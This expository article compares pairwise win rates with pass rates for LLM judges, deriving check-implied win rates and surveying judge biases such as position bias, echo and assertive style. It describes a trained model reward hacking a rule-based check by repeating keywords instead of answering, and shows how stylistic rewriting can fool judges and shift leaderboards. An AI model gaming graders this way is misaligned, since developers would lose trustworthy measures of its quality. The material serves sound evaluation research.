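# Pairwise win rate and binary pass rate: what each measures, and when a gap between them shows that a judge is being exploited

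## What do a win rate and a pass rate each measure?

To learn whether one language model answers better than another, or whether a new version improves on the old one, developers run each model on a few hundred prompts and reduce the results to a number, usually a win rate or a pass rate. A *win rate* is the share of prompts on which a grader prefers the model's answer to another model's. A *pass rate* is the share of answers that meet a fixed standard. People can do the grading, but they are slow and expensive, so developers often use a *rule-based check* or a *judge* instead. A rule-based check is a program that passes or fails an output by a fixed rule, such as a unit test for code, an exact match for a sum, or a test of format. A judge is a language model that evaluates model outputs.

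Judges are needed for tasks that nobody knows how to grade with a program, such as writing a good travel blog post about Hawaii. That task comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 mostly open-ended questions. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used MT-Bench to test whether GPT-4 could stand in for human graders. When GPT-4 and a human expert both named a winner, they agreed 85% of the time, while two human experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. When ties were included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%.

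### One prompt, two procedures

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) includes a prompt that suits both kinds of grader. The task is to summarize how to pay taxes in exactly three paragraphs, with bullet points in one of them and the words "calculate", "file" and "conclusion" somewhere in the text. Suppose model A returns three dry paragraphs that meet every requirement, while model B explains the topic more clearly and meets the other requirements but uses four paragraphs.

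The program checks each answer without comparing it to the other. It counts the paragraphs, looks for lines that begin with a bullet mark, and searches for the three words. A passes, and B fails because it has four paragraphs. The program doesn't check whether the tax advice is good.

In *pairwise judging*, the judge receives the question and both answers in one prompt and returns "A", "B" or "tie". The verdict depends on the judge's instructions. Tripathi and colleagues tell their judges to decide only which response better follows the format, so a vote for B would clearly be a mistake. A judge told to pick the more helpful answer could reasonably vote for B, since many readers would prefer a clear explanation in four paragraphs to a poor one in three.

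A judge can also grade one output at a time, which is called *pointwise judging*. Tripathi and colleagues ask the judge for a score from 1 to 7, while *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) asks it to answer "Correct" or "Incorrect". The share of "Correct" answers is also a pass rate, so a pass rate means little unless the reader knows whether a rule or a judge decided what passed.

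### The two formulas

For N prompts, let c be 1 when model A's answer to prompt i meets the standard and 0 when it does not. The *binary pass rate* of A is the average:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i(A)$$

The evaluator still has to choose what to score and how strictly. Model B met the requirements on bullets and keywords but missed the one on paragraphs, so it scores 0 if the unit is the whole prompt and 2 out of 3 if the unit is the individual requirement. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) also reports a strict and a loose figure. For the loose one, the program first strips the opening or closing line of the answer and some font markings, so that a polite preamble does not make an otherwise compliant answer fail.

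The *pairwise win rate* of A against B needs both models' answers to each prompt:

$$W(A,B) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i, \qquad v_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the judge prefers A's answer} \\ \tfrac{1}{2} & \text{if the judge declares a tie} \\ 0 & \text{if the judge prefers B's answer} \end{cases}$$

If the judge prefers A on 90 of 200 prompts, prefers B on 70 and calls 40 ties, counting each tie as half a win gives A a win rate of (90 + 20)/200, or 55%, and B a win rate of 45%. The two rates always sum to 100% under this convention. Some evaluators drop the ties instead, which gives A 90 wins out of 160, or 56%. A drawback of counting ties as half a win is that a 50% win rate can describe two models that tie on every prompt or two models that each win half the prompts outright.

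The number of ties depends heavily on the format. Tripathi and colleagues gave four judges pairs of answers that followed the instructions equally well. The judges gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of cases when grading them separately, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% when comparing them side by side.

### The opponent and the order

A win rate is always relative to an opponent. Comparing every model with every other takes many comparisons, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so most benchmarks compare each model with one fixed model, often called the anchor or baseline. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes the procedure in Arena-Hard-Auto, a well-known example. The judge writes its own solution to the prompt, then compares the model's answer with the baseline's on a five-point scale, and does so twice.

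The choice of anchor affects how accurately win rates rank models. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as anchors on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0. Comparing every pair of models took 173,250 comparisons per judge, while using a single anchor took 16,500. The paper compared each anchor's ranking with the ranking from all pairs using Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. The best anchor, a model of middling strength, scored 0.957. The worst was o3, the strongest model in the set, which scored 0.818. It beat all the other models on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts don't help rank the models that lost.

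A win rate against one opponent doesn't determine the win rate against another. Judges sometimes prefer A to B and B to C, but not A to C. Tripathi and colleagues found this inconsistency in 10.8% of samples with a small Llama 3 judge and in 7.6% with a large one.

Evaluators run the judge twice because many judges favour an answer for its position. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which gave them pairs of similar quality, and showed each pair to the judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of pairs and Claude-v1 for 24%. The inconsistent verdicts mostly favoured whichever answer came first. Newer judges still have a position bias, though its strength varies widely. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 comparisons of text summaries in which order swayed Claude-Haiku-4.5, and in 794 of them the model chose whichever summary came second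 both times. Order swayed DeepSeek-V4-Flash in only 142 comparisons, and it favoured the second summary much less strongly.

There are two common ways to combine the two runs. Zheng and colleagues count a win only when the judge prefers the same answer in both orders, and otherwise count a tie. *LaoBench* (2025), a benchmark for the Lao language, averages the two outcomes. If the judge prefers A in one order and B in the other, A scores 0.5 under both methods. If the judge prefers A in one order and calls a tie in the other, A scores 0.5 under the first method and 0.75 under the second.

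Swapping the order of the answers removes position bias from the average win rate, but it can't show which answer is better when the judge chooses by position alone. A judge that always picks the second answer would give every model a win rate of exactly 50%. Swapping can also discard correct verdicts if disagreements between the two runs count as ties. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested this rule on LLMBar, a collection that includes deliberately misleading pairs. On those pairs, the rule made every judge worse, by 3 to 13 percentage points, because it turned correct verdicts on clear-cut cases into ties. Swapping is still worth doing, but this result is a reason to report how often the two runs disagree.

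### Format and grader

The format (comparing two answers or grading one) and the grader (a judge or a rule) can vary independently, which gives four combinations.

| Format | Grader | What happens to the tax answers | Resulting figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing | Judge | The judge reads A and B together and names a winner or a tie | Pairwise win rate |
| Grading singly | Judge | The judge reads one answer and passes or fails it | Pass rate decided by a judge |
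| Grading singly | Rule | The program tests one answer | Pass rate decided by a rule |
| Comparing | Rule | A wins because A passes and B fails; equal outcomes would tie | Check-implied win rate |

The *check-implied win rate* in the last row is the win rate that would result if the rule-based check decided every comparison. Evaluators can calculate it from the pass and fail verdicts they already have. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis describes a similar conversion in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. For AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, it turns each submission's results on a *rubric* (a list of criteria, each met or not met) into synthetic head-to-head matches. There, however, judges decide whether a submission meets each criterion, so the conversion changes the format of the results but not who grades them.

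In practice, people most often compare a judge's win rate with a rule's pass rate (the first and third rows of the table), which differ in both format and grader. If a model wins 60% of comparisons and passes 40% of checks, the difference may come from the judge, the format, or the opponent, which affects only the win rate. To learn something about the judge, one has to keep the format the same and compare either its win rate with the check-implied win rate or its pass rate with the rule's pass rate on the same outputs.

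Zheng and colleagues used the same grader, GPT-4, to compare answers in pairs and to score them one at a time, then converted the scores into comparisons. The two sets of verdicts agreed 97% of the time when both methods produced a winner, but only 70% when ties were included, so most of the disagreement was over whether there was a winner.

### What each measure is good for

A win rate can reflect qualities that no rule captures, such as clarity, tone and depth of analysis. Comparing two answers also requires less of the judge than scoring them. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) reanalysed a public sample in which a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, had scored 480 answers, and found that 61% had received exactly 0.85. Scores that clustered are a poor measure of quality. Yet when the judge scored two answers differently, its ordering matched that of a stronger model 74% of the time.

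A win rate is relative, so it can rise because the opponent is weak, and it doesn't measure whether either answer was fit to use. If answers A and B both miscalculate the tax, one of them still wins or they tie. Sood accepts that win rates are not enough when a decision depends on an absolute threshold, such as one for safety.

A pass rate decided by a rule is absolute, so it stays comparable when new models arrive. Anyone who runs the program that applies the rule on the same outputs gets the same figure. But the pass rate covers only what the rule tests, and rule-writers test what is easy to program. Pyatkin and colleagues concede that many real users' requirements have no easily verifiable answer, and that their own requirements can look contrived. For example, one requirement asks for a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions.

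Both kinds of measure are in current use. Artificial Analysis runs GDPval-AA v2.1, in which a panel of judges compares the files that models produce for 220 work tasks. It publishes the results as Elo ratings, where the difference between two ratings corresponds to an expected win rate. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, it gives a model three attempts at each of 66 command-line tasks, and a test suite passes or fails each result. IFBench, built by Pyatkin and colleagues, uses rules to check requirements much like those of the tax prompt.

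When code cannot check a requirement, a judge may grade each answer on its own. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses rules to grade IFBench but GPT-4o-mini to grade FollowBench, whose requirements also cover style and situation. The standard for a pass can be strict. GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long documents, credits a task only if the answer meets every criterion in its rubric. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the leading model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 33.2% on that measure.

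### From measure to reward

Developers can also use the same verdicts to train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model in training (the *policy*) produces several answers to a prompt, a grader turns each into a number (the *reward*), and an update to the model's parameters makes highly rewarded answers more likely and poorly rewarded ones less likely. Thousands of these updates move the policy towards whatever the grader approves. A judge can supply the reward directly, as a score or a pass, or it can compare the policy's answer with another one and give 1 for a win, one half for a tie and 0 for a loss. The order of the answers matters here too, and *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of model judges, notes that developers widely use swapping to get more accurate reward signals. The reward only stands in for what the developers want, so a policy can find ways to raise it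 without doing better at the thing it represents, which is called *reward hacking*. A policy is *exploiting* a judge when it gains the judge's approval through the judge's errors and not through better outputs.

Models can also exploit rules. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model with a reward that depended only on whether its answers met checkable requirements. In one example, the model had to say how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, in at least 972 words, using "interview" five times and including "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". Its answer kept repeating the required words and never discussed the flower shop. Over the training run, the model's pass rate on IFEval, an older set of rule-checked prompts, rose from 81.1% to 92.2%, while its win rate with a judge on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2 fell from 33.5% to 21.3%. When they added a bonus or penalty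 from a separate model trained to predict human preferences, the win rate was 31.6% and the pass rate was 86.1%.

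## How far apart can the two numbers be when nothing is wrong?

A pass rate and a win rate are on different scales. If two models pass every check, each has a pass rate of 100% but a check-implied win rate of 50%, because every comparison is a tie. The gap between a judge and a check therefore has to be measured from the check-implied win rate, which can be calculated from the two pass rates.

### From two pass rates to one win rate

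On any prompt, both models pass the check, only A passes, only B passes, or both fail. If the check decides the comparison, A wins when only A passes, loses when only B passes, and ties otherwise. Counting a tie as half a win gives:

$$W_{\text{check}} = P(\text{only A}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{both pass}) + P(\text{both fail})\big]$$

The four probabilities add up to 1, so the bracket equals 1 − P(only A) − P(only B), and the formula becomes:

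$$W_{\text{check}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{only A}) - P(\text{only B})\big]$$

A's pass rate, $p_A$, is P(both pass) + P(only A), and B's pass rate, $p_B$, is P(both pass) + P(only B). Subtracting one from the other removes P(both pass), which leaves:

$$W_{\text{check}} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p_A - p_B}{2}$$

A lead of 10 points in pass rate therefore becomes a win rate of only 55%.

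Medical statisticians use the same formula to compare two treatments that either work or fail. Gasparyan, Folkvaljon and colleagues (2019), in *Adjusted Win Ratio with Stratification*, derive it by assuming that the two outcomes are independent, which makes sense when different patients receive each treatment. But two language models answer the same prompts, and they tend to pass the easy ones and fail the hard ones together. The derivation above still works because this correlation raises or lowers the "only A" and "only B" counts by the same amount.

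*Decision Models* (Zhang and Qi, 2026) tested several models on 1,000 tasks with fixed answers, such as choosing the right queue for a support ticket. Qwen3.8 got 965 right when it reasoned before answering and 782 right when it didn't. On 196 tasks only the reasoning version was right, and on 13 only the non-reasoning version was. If the two had succeeded independently, the expected counts would be about 210 and 27. The difference is 183 in both cases, so the reasoning version's check-implied win rate is 59.15% whether or not the successes are independent.

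The formula depends on counting ties as half a win. If ties were excluded, the reasoning version would win 196 of 209 comparisons, or 94%, while the counts expected under independence would give 88%. Gasparyan and colleagues explain the convention with an example of two treatments. One always scores 1, and the other scores 1 in 80% of cases and 2 in the rest. The second treatment is never worse, but it wins only 20% of comparisons, which looks like a defeat. Counting ties as half a win raises its win rate to 60%.

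### Where the gap comes from

The judge's win rate splits into the same four groups of prompts. Let *w* be A's win rate with the judge within a group. The check-implied win rate uses fixed values instead: 1 when only A passes, 0 when only B passes, and one half when the outcomes are equal. Subtracting the check-implied win rate from the judge's win rate gives the gap:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{gap} ={}& P(\text{only A})\,(w_{\text{only A}} - 1) + P(\text{only B})\,w_{\text{only B}} \\ &+ P(\text{both pass})\,(w_{\text{both pass}} - \tfrac{1}{2}) + P(\text{both fail})\,(w_{\text{both fail}} - \tfrac{1}{2})\end{aligned}$$

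The terms for "only A" and "only B" cover the split pairs, where exactly one answer passes. They differ from zero only when the judge prefers a failing answer to a passing one or calls them a tie. The "only A" term can only lower A's win rate, and the "only B" term can only raise it. The terms for pairs where both answers pass or both fail can raise or lower A's win rate. They involve no conflict with the check, because the check doesn't rank the answers in those pairs.

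A judge never contradicts the check if it always prefers the passing answer when only one of the two passes. Any gap then comes from pairs where both answers pass or both fail, and it can be as large as half those pairs' share of the prompts. If they make up 65% of the prompts, the judge's win rate can be up to 32.5 points above or below the one implied by the check.

### Two judges with the same gap

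An invented example shows how little the total reveals. Models A and B answer 1,000 prompts. Both pass on 400, only A passes on 150, only B passes on 200, and both fail on 250. A's pass rate is 55% and B's is 60%, so A's check-implied win rate is 47.5%. Two judges then compare the same answers, with these results:

| Result of the check | Prompts | Judge 1 prefers A | Contribution to gap (points) | Judge 2 prefers A | Contribution to gap (points) |
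|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 400 | 260 (65%) | +6.0 | 380 (95%) | +18.0 |
| Only A passes | 150 | 144 (96%) | −0.6 | 150 (100%) | 0.0 |
| Only B passes | 200 | 120 (60%) | +12.0 | 10 (5%) | +1.0 |
| Both fail | 250 | 200 (80%) | +7.5 | 184 (73.6%) | +5.9 |
| Total | 1,000 | 724 (72.4%) | +24.9 | 724 (72.4%) | +24.9 |

Both judges give A a win rate of 72.4%, and both have a gap of 24.9 points. But when only B passes, Judge 1 prefers A's failing answer 60% of the time, and Judge 2 prefers it 5% of the time. Nearly half of Judge 1's gap comes from split pairs, where only one answer passes. Judge 2 almost always prefers the passing answer in those pairs, and most of its gap comes from prompts where both answers pass and it prefers A's.

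Judge 1's record doesn't prove that it made mistakes, even though it looks worse than Judge 2's. Its instructions may have put helpfulness above format, as could happen with the tax summaries, or the check may be faulty. The table doesn't show that Judge 2 is reliable either, because it might prefer A's passing answers for being more accurate or merely for being longer. The four terms only show where the gap arises, so someone still has to read the answers to learn what the judge is responding to.

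Like a large gap, a small one doesn't show whether the judge agrees with the check, because errors on the two kinds of split pair can cancel. Suppose a third judge splits its votes evenly when the outcomes are equal, and picks the failing answer on 60 of the prompts that only A passes and on 60 of those that only B passes. A gets 200 + 90 + 60 + 125 = 475 wins, exactly the number the check implies, so the gap is zero even though the judge contradicted the check on 120 of the 350 split pairs.

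Two pass rates have less room to differ innocently, because a judge that grades answers one at a time doesn't have to break ties by taste. The judge's pass rate minus the rule's equals the share of outputs that only the judge accepts minus the share that only the rule accepts, so a 15-point gap means the judge and the rule disagree on at least 15% of the outputs.

### When both answers are right or both are wrong

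Pairs with equal outcomes can make up most of an evaluation. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) studied how judges handle these pairs, using benchmarks with known answers. They took hard academic questions from MMLU Pro and GPQA Diamond, factual questions from SimpleQA, school mathematics from GSM8K, and reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. They removed the options from multiple-choice questions so models had to write their own answers, and ranked between 10 and 27 models on each benchmark. A judge saw two answers, but not the reference answer, and had to choose the one it was more confident was correct. The main judge was gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The number of comparisons it made ranged from about 5,000 on GPQA Diamond to about 115,000 on BIG-Bench Hard.

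To turn these verdicts into a ranking, Remeli and Hardt fitted a Bradley-Terry model. It assigns each language model *i* a strength $\theta_i$, so that the predicted chance of *i* beating *j* is:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\theta_j - \theta_i}}$$

They compared the ranking by strength with the ranking by accuracy. They measured accuracy by matching answers to the key on three benchmarks, but on SimpleQA and GSM8K a larger language model graded the answers using the correct ones as a reference, so accuracy there depended partly on that model's judgment.

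Almost 60% of the comparisons were between two right answers or two wrong ones. The paper also reports that 26% to 37% of comparisons, depending on the benchmark, were between a right answer and a wrong one, which leaves some unaccounted for. Even so, the two rankings ordered only 6% to 9% of model pairs differently on four of the five benchmarks. On SimpleQA the figure was 20%, which is still a fair result for a judge that could answer only 4.9% of the questions itself.

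Remeli and Hardt had made the task a little easier by dropping models whose accuracy was within one point of another model's. But when they restored those models on GSM8K, raising the number of models from 27 to 41, Kendall's tau fell only from 0.85 to 0.82.

The rankings still tend to agree when the split pairs are removed. Remeli and Hardt kept only the pairs with equal correctness, and Kendall's tau fell from 0.80 to 0.68. The more accurate model still tended to win, both when the two answers were right and when they were wrong. In the formula, this means *w* tends to be above one half for that model in those groups, so a judge can give it a win rate higher than the check-implied one and still rank the models correctly.

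The paper traces part of this pattern to *echo*, a fault in which a model keeps writing after its final answer. It may repeat its last sentence many times, or invent and answer new questions. On BIG-Bench Hard, a language model used to detect echo flagged 65% of all answers. It flagged 97.8% of those from the very small Qwen3-0.6B and none from GPT-4o. In 46.7% of the pairs with equal correctness, exactly one answer had the fault.

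Less accurate models also echo more, so the correlation alone couldn't show whether judges penalized the repetition or something else about those models. Remeli and Hardt therefore took 500 pairs in which neither answer echoed and added the repetition themselves, by appending the question and answer three times. The judge in this test, OpenAI's o3, originally preferred answer A in 65% of pairs. It preferred A in 29% when the echo was added to A and in 81% when it was added to B. Nothing else about the answers was different, so the added repetition caused the change.

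On 108 pairs where one answer was right and the other wrong, the same comparison produced a difference of 7 points instead of 52, and the 95% confidence interval included zero. Remeli and Hardt conclude that the judge relies on correctness when it can and on echo when it can't. But the interval also includes an effect of 21 points, so 108 pairs are too few to rule out a moderate influence. The experiment does show that a judge can strongly prefer one of two equally correct answers for a reason most readers would share, since few people want an answer that doesn't end.

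Adjusting for other matters of style (length, headings, bold text and lists) and for a judge's preference for models from its own developer brought only modest improvements in the rankings. However, none of these models had learned to win comparisons, and Remeli and Hardt say they did not test what happens when a model does.

Their study also shows that a judge can badly misjudge how accurate models are and still rank them well. When Google's gemma-3-27b-it graded SimpleQA answers one at a time without seeing the correct answers, it accepted 91.3% of the attempted answers, though even the most accurate model got only 53.8% right. It still ranked the models better than it did through pairwise comparisons, because it rejected 7.6% to 21.6% of the answers from the three least accurate models and at most 2.2% of those from the three most accurate. But for gpt-oss-20b, grading answers one at a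 time instead of in pairs raised the share of model pairs ranked in the wrong order from 20% to 38.2%.

### Better answers, and checks that everyone passes

A judge may also respond to finer differences than an obvious fault like echo. Two programs can pass the same unit tests while one is much easier to read. If A usually writes the more readable program, a good judge will prefer A on most prompts where both pass. The gap will then be positive because A is better in a way the tests don't measure.

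A small but consistent advantage in quality can produce a large gap. Sood points out that a comparison counts a narrow win the same as a blowout. In the invented example, if A's answers were slightly clearer on all 400 prompts that both models pass, a judge sensitive enough to notice would prefer A on all 400. That would add 20 points to the gap, the same as if A's answers were vastly better.

Such gaps can get larger as models improve, because both answers pass more often. A check that nearly every answer passes is *saturated*. In Zhang and Qi's test, the reasoning version of Qwen3.8 got 965 tasks right and OpenAI's gpt-6-sol got 971. Both were right on 948 and both wrong on 12, which leaves 40 split pairs. Qwen's check-implied win rate is 49.7%. These tasks called for short, fixed answers, so a judge would have little besides correctness to compare. If a check on longer answers gave the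 same counts, a judge could agree with the check on all 40 split pairs and still give Qwen any win rate from 1.7% to 97.7%.

This matters when someone tracks a model over time. Suppose the model and its opponent both come to pass nearly every check, while the model's writing keeps improving. Its check-implied win rate will stay near 50% while its win rate with the judge keeps rising, so the gap will grow even if the judge makes no errors.

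### A different opponent

Changing the opponent can also change the gap, even if the model stays the same. In the invented example, suppose the evaluator replaces B, which passes 60% of the checks, with C, which passes 40%. A's check-implied win rate rises from 47.5% to 57.5%. If Judge 1 rates C's answers as highly as B's, A's win rate stays at 72.4% and the gap shrinks from 24.9 points to 14.9. Anyone who tracks a gap over time has to keep the opponent fixed, or at least recalculate the earlier figures against the new opponent.

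The choice of opponent can have a large effect on a judge's rankings. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared their judges' rankings with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers. With DeepSeek-v3 as the judge, the agreement between the two rankings (Kendall's tau) was 0.58 when every model faced Qwen3 32B and 0.32 when every model faced o3. They conclude that the choice of opponent matters about as much as the choice of judge.

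Check-implied win rates add up across opponents. If A's rate against B is 5 points above 50% and B's rate against C is 10 points above 50%, A's rate against C must be 15 points above 50%, because each margin is half the difference between two pass rates. A judge's win rates don't have to add up this way. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used GPT-4-Turbo to judge 20 models on AlpacaEval. GPT-4-Turbo's own answers had a win rate of 50% against GPT-4o, which had 68% against Claude 3 Opus. If these rates added up, GPT-4-Turbo would also have had 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it had 72%. Small departures like this were enough to change the rankings. When Xu and colleagues used each model in turn as the opponent for all the others, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout.

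Xu and colleagues also tested four sets of three models for circular preferences on single prompts. They found circles on 4% to 8% of prompts with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and on 21% to 23% with the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. They attribute the circles partly to position bias, but with GPT-4-Turbo some remained on prompts where swapping the answers never changed the verdict. No circles remained once they averaged over all prompts and both orders.

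Average win rates can form a cycle even when the judge makes no errors. Demler and Győrffy‐Kerekes (2026), in *Long Run Non‐Transitivity of Win Ratio and How to Rule It Out*, give an example from work on clinical trials that also applies to answer quality. Suppose model A's answers score 2 for quality on 60% of prompts and 5 on the other 40%. Model B's score 1 on 30% and 4 on 70%, and model C's always score 3. The models' scores are independent. A judge that always picks the better answer will prefer A to B 58% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time.

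A pass/fail check cannot produce such a circle, because a model with a higher pass rate than its opponent always has a check-implied win rate above 50%. Demler and Győrffy‐Kerekes prove this for independent outcomes, and the formula above extends it to correlated ones. Suppose, then, that a check passes every answer with a quality of 3 or more. The pass rates are 40% for A, 70% for B and 100% for C, and the two sets of win rates compare as follows:

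| Comparison | Win rate with the perfect judge | Check-implied win rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 58% | 35% | +23 |
| B against C | 70% | 35% | +35 |
| C against A | 60% | 80% | −20 |

The two numbers for B against C differ by 35 points, even though the judge never prefers a failing answer to a passing one and the check never passes a worse answer while failing a better one. The gap arises because on 70% of prompts both answers pass and B's is better, which counts as a full win for B under the judge and half a win under the check.

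## Why would a model judge prefer an answer that a rule rejects?

A judge may prefer a failing answer to a passing one because comparing two answers makes it give more weight to tone and polish, or because it cannot tell that the failing answer is wrong. Researchers have tested both explanations with answers from models that had not been trained to score well with a judge, so the preferences they found don't depend on such training.

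### Assertive answers that break the instructions

Tripathi and colleagues, who wrote the tax prompt, built a test in which a program could determine which answer was better. They took 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting requirements. GPT-4 wrote four answers to each prompt. One met all three requirements, and the others broke one, two or all three. String-based checks verified how well each answer complied. The researchers then had the failing answers rewritten to sound confident and authoritative, without fixing the format, and left the passing answer unchanged. Every comparison was a split pair, with the passing answer against a failing one.

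Two judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, compared the answers in pairs and also scored each one separately from 1 to 7. Before the rewriting, the judges usually ranked the passing answer higher in both formats, especially when the other answer broke several requirements. After the rewriting, their pairwise verdicts became much less accurate, especially when the failing answer broke only one or two requirements, while their separate scores stayed about as accurate as before.

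Before the rewriting, the judges had usually picked the passing answer, so they could detect many of the broken requirements. An assertive tone outweighed those failures, even though the judges were asked to assess only the formatting.

Tripathi and colleagues also paired answers that both met all three requirements, but one was written in an assertive, wordy or flattering style. The correct verdict was a tie. Judges rarely chose a tie when comparing the answers, but usually gave them equal scores when grading them separately. In the comparisons, assertiveness swayed the two large judges most, while two small judges with 3 billion parameters often favoured wordiness. So many equal scores are a little puzzling, because each score was an average of the ratings from 1 to 7, weighted by the probability the judge gave each rating, and such averages rarely match exactly. The paper doesn't explain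 why so many did.

For MT-Bench, where no program can determine which of two answers is better, Tripathi and colleagues measured how easily a judge's verdict changed. They recorded which answer each judge preferred, had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the losing answer in one of the three styles without changing its facts, and had the judge evaluate the pair again. Judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when they compared the two answers and about 9% when they scored them separately. These figures varied little between judges or styles.

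A flip isn't necessarily an error, because nobody had established which answer was better. Rewriting may have made some answers clearer, and there was no control in which o3-mini reworded an answer without adding a style. A low flip rate doesn't prove that a judge is reliable, since a judge that gave the same verdict regardless of the answers would never flip. The formatting test is better evidence for separate scoring, because its scores stayed accurate as well as stable.

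The researchers also used assertive rewriting to manipulate a leaderboard. They ranked the six models whose answers appear in MT-Bench, once from pairwise verdicts and once from separate scores that they converted into wins and losses. Then they made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive. With pairwise judging, GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B climbed considerably, although the content of their answers hadn't changed. The ranking from separate scores moved less, but its stability doesn't show that it was correct, since it placed GPT-4, by most accounts the strongest of the six, among the low-ranked models.

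### Misleading pairs and ordinary pairs

An earlier study, *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024), found the same weakness, along with conditions in which comparing answers works better. It tested judges on pairs in which people had labelled the better answer. Of these, 319 pairs came from the misleading part of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks polished but doesn't follow the instruction. Another 1,131 judgments came from MT-Bench, whose answers weren't designed to mislead.

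The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human label. "Notes first" is PREPAIR, the remedy Jeong and colleagues propose. The judge first writes an assessment of each answer without seeing the other, then compares the answers using both assessments.

| Judge | Misleading: separate scores | Misleading: comparing | Misleading: notes first | Ordinary: separate scores | Ordinary: comparing | Ordinary: notes first |
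|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 54.2 | 51.6 | 60.7 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 78.1 | 61.7 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 80.9 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 86.2 | 52.3 | 69.4 | 69.5 |

On the misleading pairs, every judge did worse when comparing answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo matched the label only 36% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance, so it was favoring the worse answers for their polish. Stronger judges were less vulnerable, and for GPT-4o the difference between the two formats was only 2 points.

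On the ordinary pairs, every judge did 5 to 17 points better when comparing two answers than when scoring them separately. Some of that lead may come from how Jeong and colleagues calculated the separate scores. For MT-Bench they used the score the judge wrote down, which can easily be the same for two close answers. For the misleading pairs they averaged over the judge's probabilities, which can distinguish such answers.

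To find out why comparison failed, they asked a judge to list the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing, then read its explanations for 100 wrong verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the flaws of the worse answer and chosen it anyway. Asking for explanations alone didn't help much, and GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the misleading pairs fell from 68% to 63%.

Some of these "wrong" verdicts are debatable. In the paper's example, the judge had to choose a witty headline summarising an article about a study linking spinach to intelligence. It chose "Spinach It To Win: Eating Spinach Can Boost Your Brain Power!" The human label was "Spinach: The New Brain Food, or Just Another Leafy Green?", which many readers would consider the poorer summary. Whether an answer follows a formatting rule is less debatable.

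PREPAIR helped the weaker judges most. To test whether the gain came from taking notes on each answer separately or just from taking notes, Jeong and colleagues had the judge write the same kind of notes with both answers in view. With GPT-4o-mini, that version scored 68.7% on the misleading pairs, hardly better than plain comparison, while PREPAIR scored 78.1%. With GPT-4o, the two versions scored the same. PREPAIR needs extra calls to the judge, although evaluators can reuse the notes on an answer when comparing it with other answers. It also lowered the scores of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 on the ordinary pairs by about 3 points.

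### When separate scores can't tell answers apart

Separate scoring works poorly for choosing between answers to the same prompt, because many answers can get the same score. This matters in *best-of-n selection*, where a system produces several answers to a prompt and a judge picks the one to use. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this with four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of the pairs tied.

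Landesberg measured how much of the possible improvement the judge achieved, using reference labels that came with the data as the standard of quality:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of the judge's picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}{\text{quality of the best answers} - \text{quality of random picks}}$$

Recovery is 0% if the judge's picks are no better than random and 100% if the judge always picks the best answer. Suppose four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick has an average quality of 0.74, so a perfect judge would gain 0.16. A judge that gives all four the same score gains nothing, even if it correctly scores them higher than the answers to another prompt. In the main test, GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%.

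Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare answers directly on 7,000 pairs. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The total included 500 easy pairs with a deliberately unhelpful answer, which inflated recovery in both formats. A more informative result comes from the 3,662 pairs on which the separate scores had tied even though the reference labels favoured one answer. GPT-5 named a winner in 97.9% of these pairs, with an accuracy of 78.5%, so comparing them directly revealed real differences that the separate scores had hidden.

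This doesn't contradict Tripathi and colleagues' formatting test, because the answers differed in other ways and no rule decided which was better. Landesberg acknowledges that the reference labels are only a proxy for quality. If the labels are biased toward some of the same stylistic features as GPT-5's judgments, its comparisons will look more accurate than they are.

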